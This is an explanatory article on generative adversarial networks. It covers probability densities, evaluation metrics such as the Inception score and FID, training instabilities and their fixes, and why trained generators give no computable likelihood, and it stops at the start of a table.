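# Generative adversarial networks and probability: adversarial training, missing likelihoods and attempts to estimate densities

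## Densities, likelihoods and models that only produce samples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new examples of data, most often images. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a random vector z, the latent code, into a sample G(z). The latent code comes from a simple distribution, the prior, which is usually Gaussian. The discriminator, D, scores how likely an input is to be real rather than generated. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014.

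A GAN trained on photographs of faces can produce many new faces, but it gives no usable figure for how probable a particular photograph is. Such a figure would help flag unusual inputs or estimate how often a rare event occurs. Researchers have tried several ways of extracting it from a trained GAN, using a few ideas from probability.

### Density and probability

When a quantity varies continuously, each exact value has probability zero. A model therefore assigns each point a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that the quantity falls there. A density can exceed 1. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 everywhere in that interval, and the probability that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

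Densities change when the space stretches. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, works the simplest case. Let z lie evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1, and let x = 2z. The same total probability now fills an interval twice as long, so the density of x is 1/2 between 0 and 2. In two dimensions, a map that doubles one coordinate and triples the other multiplies every area by six and divides the density by six. The general rule, for a smooth invertible map x = f(z) with as many outputs as inputs, is

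p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around z. Only a square matrix has a determinant, so f must have as many outputs as inputs. It must also be invertible, so that each x comes from exactly one z. A typical GAN generator maps a short latent code to a much larger image, so the rule in this form does not apply to it.

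### Log-likelihood and its units

The likelihood of a model is the density it assigns to observed data. Researchers work with its logarithm because the density of an image is usually a product of thousands of factors, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. To compare models, they average the log-likelihood over held-out data, which are examples not used in training. The result is in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Halving the density, as in the example above, lowers the log-likelihood by one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

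Larger images have more terms in the sum, so the usual figure for natural images is the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower is better. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets it as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would use for each colour value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, which makes 3,072 dimensions. A uniform model, which treats all 256 values of a colour as equally likely, scores 8.00 bits per dimension, the same as storing the image uncompressed. In the 2016 comparison, a multivariate Gaussian scored 4.70 and the best network 3.00. The second-best network scored 3.07, which amounts to about 215 more bits per image than the best and a likelihood lower by an average factor of 2 to the power 215.

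Pixel values in such images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a density describes a continuous quantity. A model can therefore raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating its density in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. If it spreads its probability evenly over 256 spikes, each 0.001 wide, the density on each spike is 1 / (256 × 0.001), or about 3.9. The negative log-likelihood is then roughly minus 2 bits per dimension, which no compression scheme could achieve. Making the spikes ten times narrower lowers it by another 3.3 bits. Testing on held-out images does not reveal the problem, since their pixels are whole numbers too.

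The remedy is dequantisation: before fitting the density, researchers add to each pixel value a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Spikes stop paying, because most of the noisy values fall in the gaps between them. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, show what the resulting number means. Write q for the continuous density, and let Q(x) be the integral of q(x + u) over all noise vectors u with entries between 0 and 1. Q(x) is an ordinary probability for the original whole-number image x. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

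average of log q on noisy images ≤ average of log Q on the original images

The continuous score is thus a lower bound on the score of a discrete model. Because no probability exceeds 1, the discrete model's score cannot rise above zero, and *Flow++* (2019) concludes that the density therefore cannot collapse onto the discrete values. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes dequantisation as standard practice, but notes a complication for diffusion models, which are trained with Gaussian noise around each pixel value and tested with uniform noise.

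With dequantised pixels, the uniform model has a density of 1/256 in each dimension, so its negative log-likelihood is 8 bits per dimension. If the pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change-of-variables rule multiplies the density by 256 in each dimension, and the same model's negative log-likelihood becomes 0 bits. A log-likelihood therefore means little without the units of the data and the noise added to them.

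### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the average log ratio of their densities, taken over draws from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value can depend on their order. Suppose p is uniform between 0 and 2, and q is uniform between 0 and 1. Every draw from q lands where q's density is twice p's, so KL(q ‖ p) is one bit. Half the draws from p land where q's density is zero, so KL(p ‖ q) is infinite.

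Now let p be the distribution of the data and q the model. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log p minus the average of log q, both over real data. Only the second average, the model's expected log-likelihood, depends on q, so raising the log-likelihood of the data (maximum likelihood training) amounts to lowering this divergence. A model that gives zero density to one kind of real image has an infinite divergence, however well it fits the rest.

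### Models with a likelihood and models without

Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, surveys the main families of generative model. Apart from GANs, each offers some access to a likelihood:

- Autoregressive models, the family behind large language models, predict each element of the data from those before it, and the product of these conditional probabilities is an exact likelihood.
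- Normalising flows chain invertible maps that carry a Gaussian to the data, so the change-of-variables rule gives an exact density.
- Variational autoencoders decode a latent code into a distribution over outputs and supply a lower bound on the log-likelihood, not its value.
- Diffusion models reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise; their training objective derives from a similar lower bound, while the density itself is typically intractable.

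A GAN does not provide a likelihood function. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, class GANs as implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating data. Prescribed models, by contrast, have an explicit log-likelihood function. The paper takes this distinction from a 1984 statistics paper. Implicit models are common in the sciences. A population geneticist, for example, may know a mechanism well enough to simulate it but be unable to calculate the probability of a particular outcome.

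The procedure does determine a distribution, in the sense that the frequencies of different outcomes settle down over many runs, but the user has no practical way to evaluate the distribution's density at a chosen point. More effort would not always solve this problem. Tewari treats generation and density estimation as different tasks, and points to settings in which one is computationally easy and the other is provably hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

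### Measuring samples

GANs do not provide a likelihood, so researchers needed another way to compare them. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) stated that high likelihood on test data was not their main goal. They first asked paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones, but the results changed drastically once annotators received feedback on their mistakes. They therefore proposed an automatic measure, the Inception score, named after the image classifier it uses.

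The classifier assigns each generated image x a set of label probabilities, p(y|x). An image of a recognisable object should get one confident label, and a varied set of images should get many different labels. The score combines these requirements by taking the exponential of the average KL divergence between p(y|x) and p(y), the label probabilities averaged over all the generated images. It ranges from 1 to the number of classes, which is 1,000 for the usual classifier. A generator that always produces the same image scores 1, because p(y|x) and p(y) are then identical. A generator that has memorised one clear image for each class scores 1,000, although it has lost nearly all the variety of the data. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) lists inflated scores under mode collapse, where a generator produces very similar samples, among the measure's limitations.

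The Inception score also makes no comparison with real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, addressed this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through the same classifier, but kept the activations of a late layer in place of the labels. They then summarised each set of activations by its mean and covariance, as if it were Gaussian. With mean m and covariance C for the real images, and m′ and C′ for the generated ones, the FID is

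‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^(1/2))

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. To test the measure, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces by degrees, with blur, noise, black rectangles, swirls and an admixture of unrelated pictures. The FID rose steadily with the damage, whereas the Inception score fluctuated, stayed flat or in the worst case fell.

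The FID became the standard measure, but its weaknesses are well documented. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes it as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for a distance in feature space, not an exact distance between the distributions of the images themselves. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that the features come from a network trained to recognise objects, which learns to disregard texture and sharpness that people notice. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), the number of samples can materially affect comparisons between models even at practical scales.

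The clearest sign of trouble with FID is that generated images can now score better than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. They lowered a generator's FID to 0.72 by training it directly on the distance, yet generated images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. They also propose a ratio that averages over six feature networks and equals 1 for the validation photographs, and their best result on it is 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the underlying failure "Fréchet hacking", in which a generator improves quickly on the features it trains against and much more slowly on others.

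Better features might fix some of this, but they would not turn the Inception score or the FID into a likelihood. Both assign one number to a whole collection of images rather than a density to each image.

### GANs in 2026

GANs no longer lead in image generation. They became popular because their samples were more realistic than those of variational autoencoders and normalising flows, but Tewari judged in 2025 that diffusion models rival or surpass GANs and train far more stably. By July 2026, *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* had named diffusion and flow matching, a closely related method, as the state of the art. Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they typically run their network many times to produce one image, whereas a GAN generator needs a single pass.

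Because of that difference, adversarial training is now also used as a finishing step for diffusion models. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces this development from sharper one-step images to one-step text-to-video generation, then to video streamed in real time. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) uses an adversarial loss to train a text-to-image model that works in one or a few steps, because it performed better than the alternative, especially with a single step. For reasons other than speed, *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) continues training finished diffusion models with a discriminator's loss added to the original objective. It applies the new loss only at the less noisy stages, because at the noisiest ones the model's prediction is not yet a meaningful image.

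Other methods can also fill this role. Yang and colleagues used their Fréchet loss, without a discriminator, to convert multi-step generators into one-step ones. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) pretrains a network and then refines it as a one-step generator by matching generated and real images in feature space. Both methods produce a network that maps random noise to an image in one pass. Unless that map is invertible and has a computable Jacobian determinant, the network is an implicit model like a GAN, and it gives users samples but no density.

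## How the generator and the discriminator are trained

A GAN's two networks share a single score. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise it and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the score as

V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E_data is an average over real examples, E_z is an average over latent codes, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x is real. The term log D(x) reaches its maximum of zero when the discriminator gives every real example a probability of 1, and log(1 − D(G(z))) reaches the same maximum when the discriminator gives every generated sample a probability of 0. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything scores −log 4, or about −1.386.

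The generator affects only the term that contains G(z), so it can lower the score only by producing samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. The game is a minimax problem whose solution is the generator against which the best possible discriminator scores lowest. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, for a fixed generator, training the discriminator is a form of maximum likelihood training. This training maximizes the likelihood of the labels "real" and "generated", not the likelihood of the images.

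### One round of training

Each round of the 2014 algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes from the prior, turn them into samples with G, and draw an equally large batch of real examples.
2. Compute the score on these two batches, and move D's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Draw new latent codes, and move G's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), leaving D unchanged.

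Steps 1 and 2 can run several times before step 3. Goodfellow and colleagues ran them once, which was the cheapest option.

Step 3 uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for each sample. It multiplies the derivative of log(1 − D(x)) with respect to the pixels of x = G(z) by the derivative of those pixels with respect to G's parameters. The discriminator supplies a direction of change for every pixel, and the generator's parameters shift to produce that change. The generator never receives a real image. A GAN can train without the density of G(z) because no step uses it.

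### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Suppose the generator stays fixed and its samples have density p_g. The score is then an integral over all possible inputs:

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

An unrestricted discriminator can take any value at each x, so the maximum can be found point by point. With a = p_data(x), b = p_g(x) and y = D(x), the quantity to maximise is a log y + b log(1 − y). Its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

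D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

It equals 1/2 where the two densities agree and approaches 1 where real data are much more common than generated samples.

Now let m be the average of the two densities, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D* = p_data/(2m) and 1 − D* = p_g/(2m). Substituting these into the score gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences from p_data and p_g to m = (p_data + p_g)/2. It is symmetric and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It never exceeds log 2, because m is at least half of each density. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator minimises the JSD. The game's lowest possible value is then −log 4, reached when p_g equals p_data and D* is 1/2 everywhere.

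A case with two outcomes shows the arithmetic. Real data are A or B with probability 0.5 each, while the generator produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The optimal discriminator gives A a value of 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385, and B a value of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. The value of the game is

0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 + 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 ≈ −1.285

This is about 0.101 above −log 4, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is half of that, or about 0.051 nats.

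### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this minimum, under three assumptions:

- Both networks have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any function.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum at every step.
- Each update changes the distribution p_g itself, by a small amount, and not the parameters of a network.

Under these assumptions the game's value is a convex function of p_g. It has a single minimum, and small steps downhill lead there.

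None of the assumptions holds in practice. A real network can represent only a limited family of distributions. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much computation and, with a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. Gradient descent updates the generator's parameters, and the value is no longer convex as a function of those parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded this gap and pointed to how well neural networks perform in practice. The derivation also assumes that both distributions have densities on the same space, which is doubtful for images.

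### The saturating loss and its replacement

The original generator loss, log(1 − D), works poorly early in training, when generated samples are easy to recognise. The discriminator usually computes an unbounded score s and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −D, so if the discriminator gives a sample a 0.01 probability of being real, the gradient at s is only 1% of its largest possible size. The generator therefore learns least from its worst samples, a problem researchers call saturation.

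Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. This non-saturating loss has a derivative of −(1 − D), so the same sample now gives 99% of the largest gradient. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) notes that the change alters only the gradient's scale. That is true of a single sample, but in a batch the scale acts as a weight, and the new loss gives more weight to samples that the discriminator rejects.

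Replacing the original loss with the non-saturating one does not remove the underlying difficulty. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained an early convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank as the discriminator improved, by five orders of magnitude in the best case after 4,000 steps. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged, and its updates visibly worsened the samples. The convergence proof requires an optimal discriminator, but in these experiments a nearly optimal one made the generator's updates worse.

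The new loss also changes what the generator minimises. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of

KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD(p_g, p_data)

The Jensen–Shannon term has a minus sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The KL term averages over generated samples, not real ones, so it heavily penalises unrealistic samples but barely penalises failing to cover some of the real data. Arjovsky and Bottou took this to explain why GANs produce good-looking samples but leave out parts of the data. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* questions whether the theorem is correct. The algebra holds if both distributions have densities and the discriminator is exactly optimal. Real training meets neither condition, so the theorem is at best a partial explanation.

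### Mode collapse

The 2014 paper warned of mode collapse, in which a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may map many latent codes to the same output. In a milder form, called mode dropping, the generator produces varied samples but omits some kinds of example.

The two-outcome case shows how collapse can happen. The optimal discriminator gives A a value of 0.385 and B a value of 0.714. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's best response is to produce B every time rather than move to equal shares. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then rises from 0.051 to 0.216 nats, even though the generator's loss has improved. A newly optimal discriminator gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 1/3, so the generator's best response is now to produce only A. The two networks can alternate like this indefinitely. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) states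 the general rule that the optimal generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the points with the highest scores.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces mode dropping to the original loss treating real and generated samples separately. If a single boundary divides the two groups, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary. The loss does not require the samples to spread out among the real examples.

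### The Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Turning one distribution into another means moving probability, and each amount moved is multiplied by the distance it travels. The earth mover's distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. In the two-outcome case, if A lies at 0 and B at 1, the generator must move 0.3 of its probability a distance of 1, from A to B, so the earth mover's distance is 0.3.

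The earth mover's distance has the clearest advantage over the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the distributions do not overlap, as is common with images. For example, suppose probability is spread evenly along each of two parallel line segments a distance t apart. The earth mover's distance between them is t, so it shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 whenever the segments are apart and zero when they coincide, so its gradient is zero at every separation above zero and cannot guide the generator.

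Searching over all ways of moving the probability is intractable, but the distance has an equivalent form:

W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of { E_data[f(x)] − E_z[f(G(z))] }

The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. In the two-outcome case, f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz. Its average is 0.5 on the data and 0.2 on the generated samples, so the difference is again 0.3. A neural network called the critic serves as f and outputs an unbounded score rather than a probability.

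To keep the critic roughly Lipschitz, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update. They updated the critic five times for each generator update. In this setup a better critic helps, because the gradient does not vanish as the critic approaches its optimum. Training the critic close to its optimum also prevents the generator from collapsing onto the points that a fixed critic scores highest. The critic's loss followed sample quality during training, so users could monitor progress with it. However, Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint".

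Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping drove most weights to the two ends of the allowed range and produced overly simple critics. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients either exploded or vanished at all three clipping thresholds they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

10 × (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

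Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample, and ∇D is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its input. The target for the gradient's length is 1 because the optimal critic's gradient has that length almost everywhere along the lines joining matched points of the two distributions.

To test the method, the researchers trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on 32 × 32 ImageNet images. With the penalty, 189 of them reached an Inception score of 5, compared with 42 under the standard loss. The researchers had defined the set of architectures they sampled from, and they did not claim that it represented all useful designs. For equivalent architectures, they reported similar sample quality with the penalty and with the standard loss, so the main gain was reliability.

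### Why training can circle the solution

A good measure of distance does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach its minimum. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a GAN that has only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All real data lie at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator's score is ψx, where ψ is its slope. The solution is θ = ψ = 0. With the original loss and very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

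dθ/dt = cψ and dψ/dt = −cθ

where c is a positive number, the discriminator's current probability for the generated point. The quantity θ² + ψ² therefore never changes, and the parameters circle the solution without approaching it. When the generator arrives at the correct output, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest, so it carries the generator past the target.

Finite steps can move the parameters further from the solution. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, where c is 0.5, one simultaneous step of size 0.2 leaves θ at 1 and moves ψ to −0.1. The squared distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.01, and it keeps growing with every step. If the networks update alternately, the parameters settle into a stable orbit.

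Mescheder and colleagues found that Wasserstein GANs also fail to converge in this example when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, with either clipping or the gradient penalty. The penalty pulls the slope's size towards 1, but at the solution the slope should be 0. They proposed penalties centred on zero:

R1 = (γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real data

R2 is the same average over generated data, and γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN, either penalty adds the term −γψ to the rate of change of ψ. This term acts like friction, so the parameters spiral inwards. For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence, meaning that under certain conditions, training that starts close enough to a solution will reach it. They also used R1 to train models of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and of faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, where training without a penalty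 soon collapsed. The theory does not fully explain practice, since the Wasserstein gradient penalty fails in the Dirac-GAN but works well in many real applications.

Researchers still use the Dirac-GAN to test new methods. Many GANs produce their final images with a running average of the generator's weights. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) found that, in the Dirac-GAN, this averaging narrows the orbit around the equilibrium but does not end it. Pulling the generator towards its own past average during training made it converge.

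### Training recipes from 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues combined the zero-centred penalties with a relativistic loss, first proposed in 2018, which compares each generated sample with a real one. Let D again be an unbounded score and σ the sigmoid function. In the notation of Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, the losses are

discriminator: −log σ(D(x) − D(G(z)))
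generator: −log σ(D(G(z)) − D(x))

The comparison in effect creates a boundary near each real example, so the generator can no longer minimize the loss by moving its samples across one shared boundary. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this loss has no local minima that correspond to mode dropping. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on it may still fail to converge, and that adding R1 or R2 makes training locally convergent.

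They tested the combination on StackedMNIST, whose images each contain three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds. With R1 alone, training diverged under both the original and the relativistic loss, whatever the penalty's strength. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both losses, but the generator produced only 693 of the kinds with the original loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. The convergence proof doesn't rule out the failure of R1 alone, because it covers only training that is already near a solution. Early on, a penalty on real data does little to restrain the discriminator's gradients on generated data.

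Stable training allowed Huang and colleagues to simplify StyleGAN2, a leading face generator from 2020 that relies on many special techniques. Removing these techniques worsened its FID on 256 × 256 faces from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network design lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the architecture, although the researchers credit the loss with making the redesign possible. After longer training, their model, R3GAN, reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They did not test it on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels.

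Later work applied similar losses to larger models. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained GAT, a transformer-based GAN, on images compressed by a variational autoencoder. To avoid computing second derivatives, they approximated the penalties by adding slight noise to an image and measuring how much the discriminator's score changed. Enlarging the networks without other changes often made training diverge, so they made the learning rate inversely proportional to the network's width. GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on 256 × 256 ImageNet after 60 epochs.

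In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, the successor to GAT, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) kept the discriminator small and enlarged only the generator, without needing to lower the learning rate. Their generator produces images at intermediate stages, which often differed greatly from the final image. Adding a loss term that pulls the stages together helped lower the FID to 1.56. The one-step generator in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, which is not a GAN, scored 1.19. Both figures are below the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation photographs, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which model's images are more realistic.

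Lin and colleagues identified another source of instability. The adversarial loss requires the generated distribution to match the data, but it does not determine which latent code should produce which image. If the prior and the data are both standard Gaussians, for instance, G(z) = z and G(z) = −z are equally good solutions, so the generator can keep drifting between solutions during training. Lin and colleagues gave the latent code as many dimensions as the image and penalized the squared distance between G(z) and z, weakening this penalty as training proceeded. In the Gaussian example, the penalty selects G(z) = z. It allowed them to train standard transformers, which had diverged without it, and a 112-layer generator reached an FID of 1.94.

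The 2014 losses are still used. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used the original discriminator loss and the non-saturating generator loss to turn SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. The generator starts as a copy of SDXL. The discriminator reads features from a frozen image-recognition network and outputs many scores for each image. Researchers usually average these scores before applying the R1 gradient penalty, but equal and opposite gradients then cancel and go unpenalised. Li and colleagues instead penalised the gradient of each score. They also needed Lipschitz controls because a plain transformer discriminator collapsed.

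Training still deteriorated over long runs. Li and colleagues traced the problem to earlier methods' practice of mixing the features randomly in a way that is chosen once and then kept fixed. The discriminator scored real images about 5 points higher than generated ones with the mixing used in training, but the gap fell to about zero when they substituted a new random mixing without retraining the discriminator. Choosing a new random mixing every 5,000 steps during training prevented the late decline.

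## Why a trained generator does not give a likelihood

A trained generator does not give a likelihood for three separate reasons. Most generators put all their probability on a surface that has zero volume in pixel space, so no density exists there. Where a density does exist, computing it for an image x requires finding every latent code that produces x, and no general method is guaranteed to find them all. Adversarial training also never uses the density, so it gives designers no reason to choose a generator whose density they could compute.

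### Distributions and densities

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every region of a space, but not every distribution has a density that integrates to those probabilities. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a distribution has a density exactly when every region of zero volume has zero probability. For this reason, *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) uses separate symbols for a distribution and its density.

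A generator G defines a distribution. The probability of a region is the probability that the latent input z takes a value for which G(z) falls inside it. For example, if z comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the generator G(z) = (z, z²) maps each latent number to a point on a parabola in the plane. The second output is below 1 when z lies between −1 and 1, which has a probability of about 0.683. A user who did not know the formula could estimate this probability by drawing 10,000 samples and counting how many have a second output below 1, with a typical error of about 0.005.

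The parabola has length but no area, yet all the probability lies on it. Any point off the curve has a small disc around it that contains no samples, so the density there is zero. On the curve, the density has no finite value. A sample falls inside a small square of side s centred on the origin when z lies between −s/2 and s/2, which has a probability of about 0.399s. Dividing by the area, s², gives an average density of about 0.399/s, which is roughly 4 for a side of 0.1, 40 for a side of 0.01 and 400 for a side of 0.001.

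A function that is zero everywhere off the curve integrates to zero over the plane, whatever values it takes on the curve, so it cannot be a density, which must integrate to 1. The two outputs have no joint density because z determines both, although each has a density on its own.

### Thin surfaces in image generators

*Progressive GAN*, a face generator described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), has the same problem on a much larger scale. It turns 512 latent numbers into an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,145,728 numbers. So its possible outputs, called the generator manifold, form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a space of more than three million.

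Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a generator network consists of affine layers and standard nonlinearities, its outputs lie in a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the latent code. When the code has fewer dimensions than the image, these surfaces have zero volume, so the generator has no density in pixel space. This does not hold for every continuous function, since mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square.

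Some generators use far more random numbers than their latent code contains. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which also has a 512-number code but adds a fresh image of random noise at each of its 18 layers. There are two layers for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024, so the noise images contain 2,796,192 numbers. Even counting these as part of the latent code, the generator has 349,024 fewer random numbers than output values, so its outputs still have zero volume. The noise affects details such as the placement of individual hairs but does not change identity or pose.

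Stored images consist of whole numbers, so each one has an ordinary probability, the chance that the generator's output rounds to it. But for a real photograph, this probability is likely to be zero or far too small to estimate by sampling, because the output would have to fall within half a colour level of the photograph at all 3,145,728 values at once.

Some tasks need only samples from the distribution. *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference* (2026) points out that a generator without a density can still help remove noise from a measurement. The user draws many samples and averages them, giving more weight to those that better explain the noisy measurement. This calculation uses the density of the noise but not that of the generator.

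### Finding every latent code

A generator with as many latent numbers as outputs can have a density, but several latent codes may produce the same output. Winterhalder (2026), in *Unifying Generative Models with Path Integrals*, gives the extended change-of-variables rule for this situation:

p(x) = sum of p(z) / |det J(z)| over every z with G(z) = x

His example is G(z) = z², which is also the second output of the parabola generator. Every positive x comes from two codes, √x and −√x, and the derivative has size 2√x at both. Therefore

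p(x) = [p(√x) + p(−√x)] / (2√x)

On the right-hand side, p is the density of the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the density at x = 1 is (0.242 + 0.242)/2 = 0.242. A search that found only z = 1 would give 0.121, with no sign that half the density was missing. The density rises without limit as x approaches 0 but still integrates to 1, so it is a proper density.

Neural networks usually have no formula that lists the solutions. Winterhalder describes the search as a root-finding problem with "no guarantee of completeness". Even deciding whether a solution exists can be hard. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If the user knows which units are active, finding z only requires solving a system of linear equations, but the number of possible combinations of active units can grow exponentially with the number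 of units. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proved that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete for four-layer ReLU networks, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it.

*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) strengthened this result by turning a logic puzzle into a generator. Each latent number represents a true-or-false variable, and some hidden units each represent a condition such as "A or B or not C". Each of these units outputs 0 if its condition holds and 1 if it fails. The network adds up these outputs, so a latent code that produces a total of 0 solves the puzzle.

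If a standard conjecture about such puzzles is true, no algorithm can handle every network with n latent numbers in substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512 latent numbers. Under similar conjectures, Duman Keles and Hegde also proved exponential lower bounds for deciding whether any output comes close to x.

These results concern the worst case, and trained generators may be easier to invert. The proofs for exact inversion use networks with only one or two outputs, whereas an image generator has many more outputs than latent numbers. Duman Keles and Hegde cite earlier work that found efficient methods for networks whose layers expand enough or whose weights are random. However, when a network expands its latent code, no density exists in pixel space, so recovering z can at most help to compute a different quantity, the density along the surface.

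Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan give a more general formula that does not require listing the solutions. The density is the probability that every output is at or below the corresponding value in x, differentiated with respect to each of those values in turn. For G(z) = z², the output is at or below x when z lies between −√x and √x, and differentiating the probability of that range gives the same density as before.

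They call the calculation intractable for deep generators with more outputs than latent numbers, because the user cannot determine the relevant set of codes, may be unable to integrate over it, and must then take a derivative in very many dimensions. Even unlimited computing power would not help if such a generator has no added noise. For the parabola, for example, the formula gives zero everywhere off the curve and no value on it.

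### Winterhalder's five cases

A generator's output can have a density that no one can compute. Winterhalder distinguishes five cases, based on the noise added to the output and how the generator maps latent codes to outputs.

| Generator | Does a density exist? | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|
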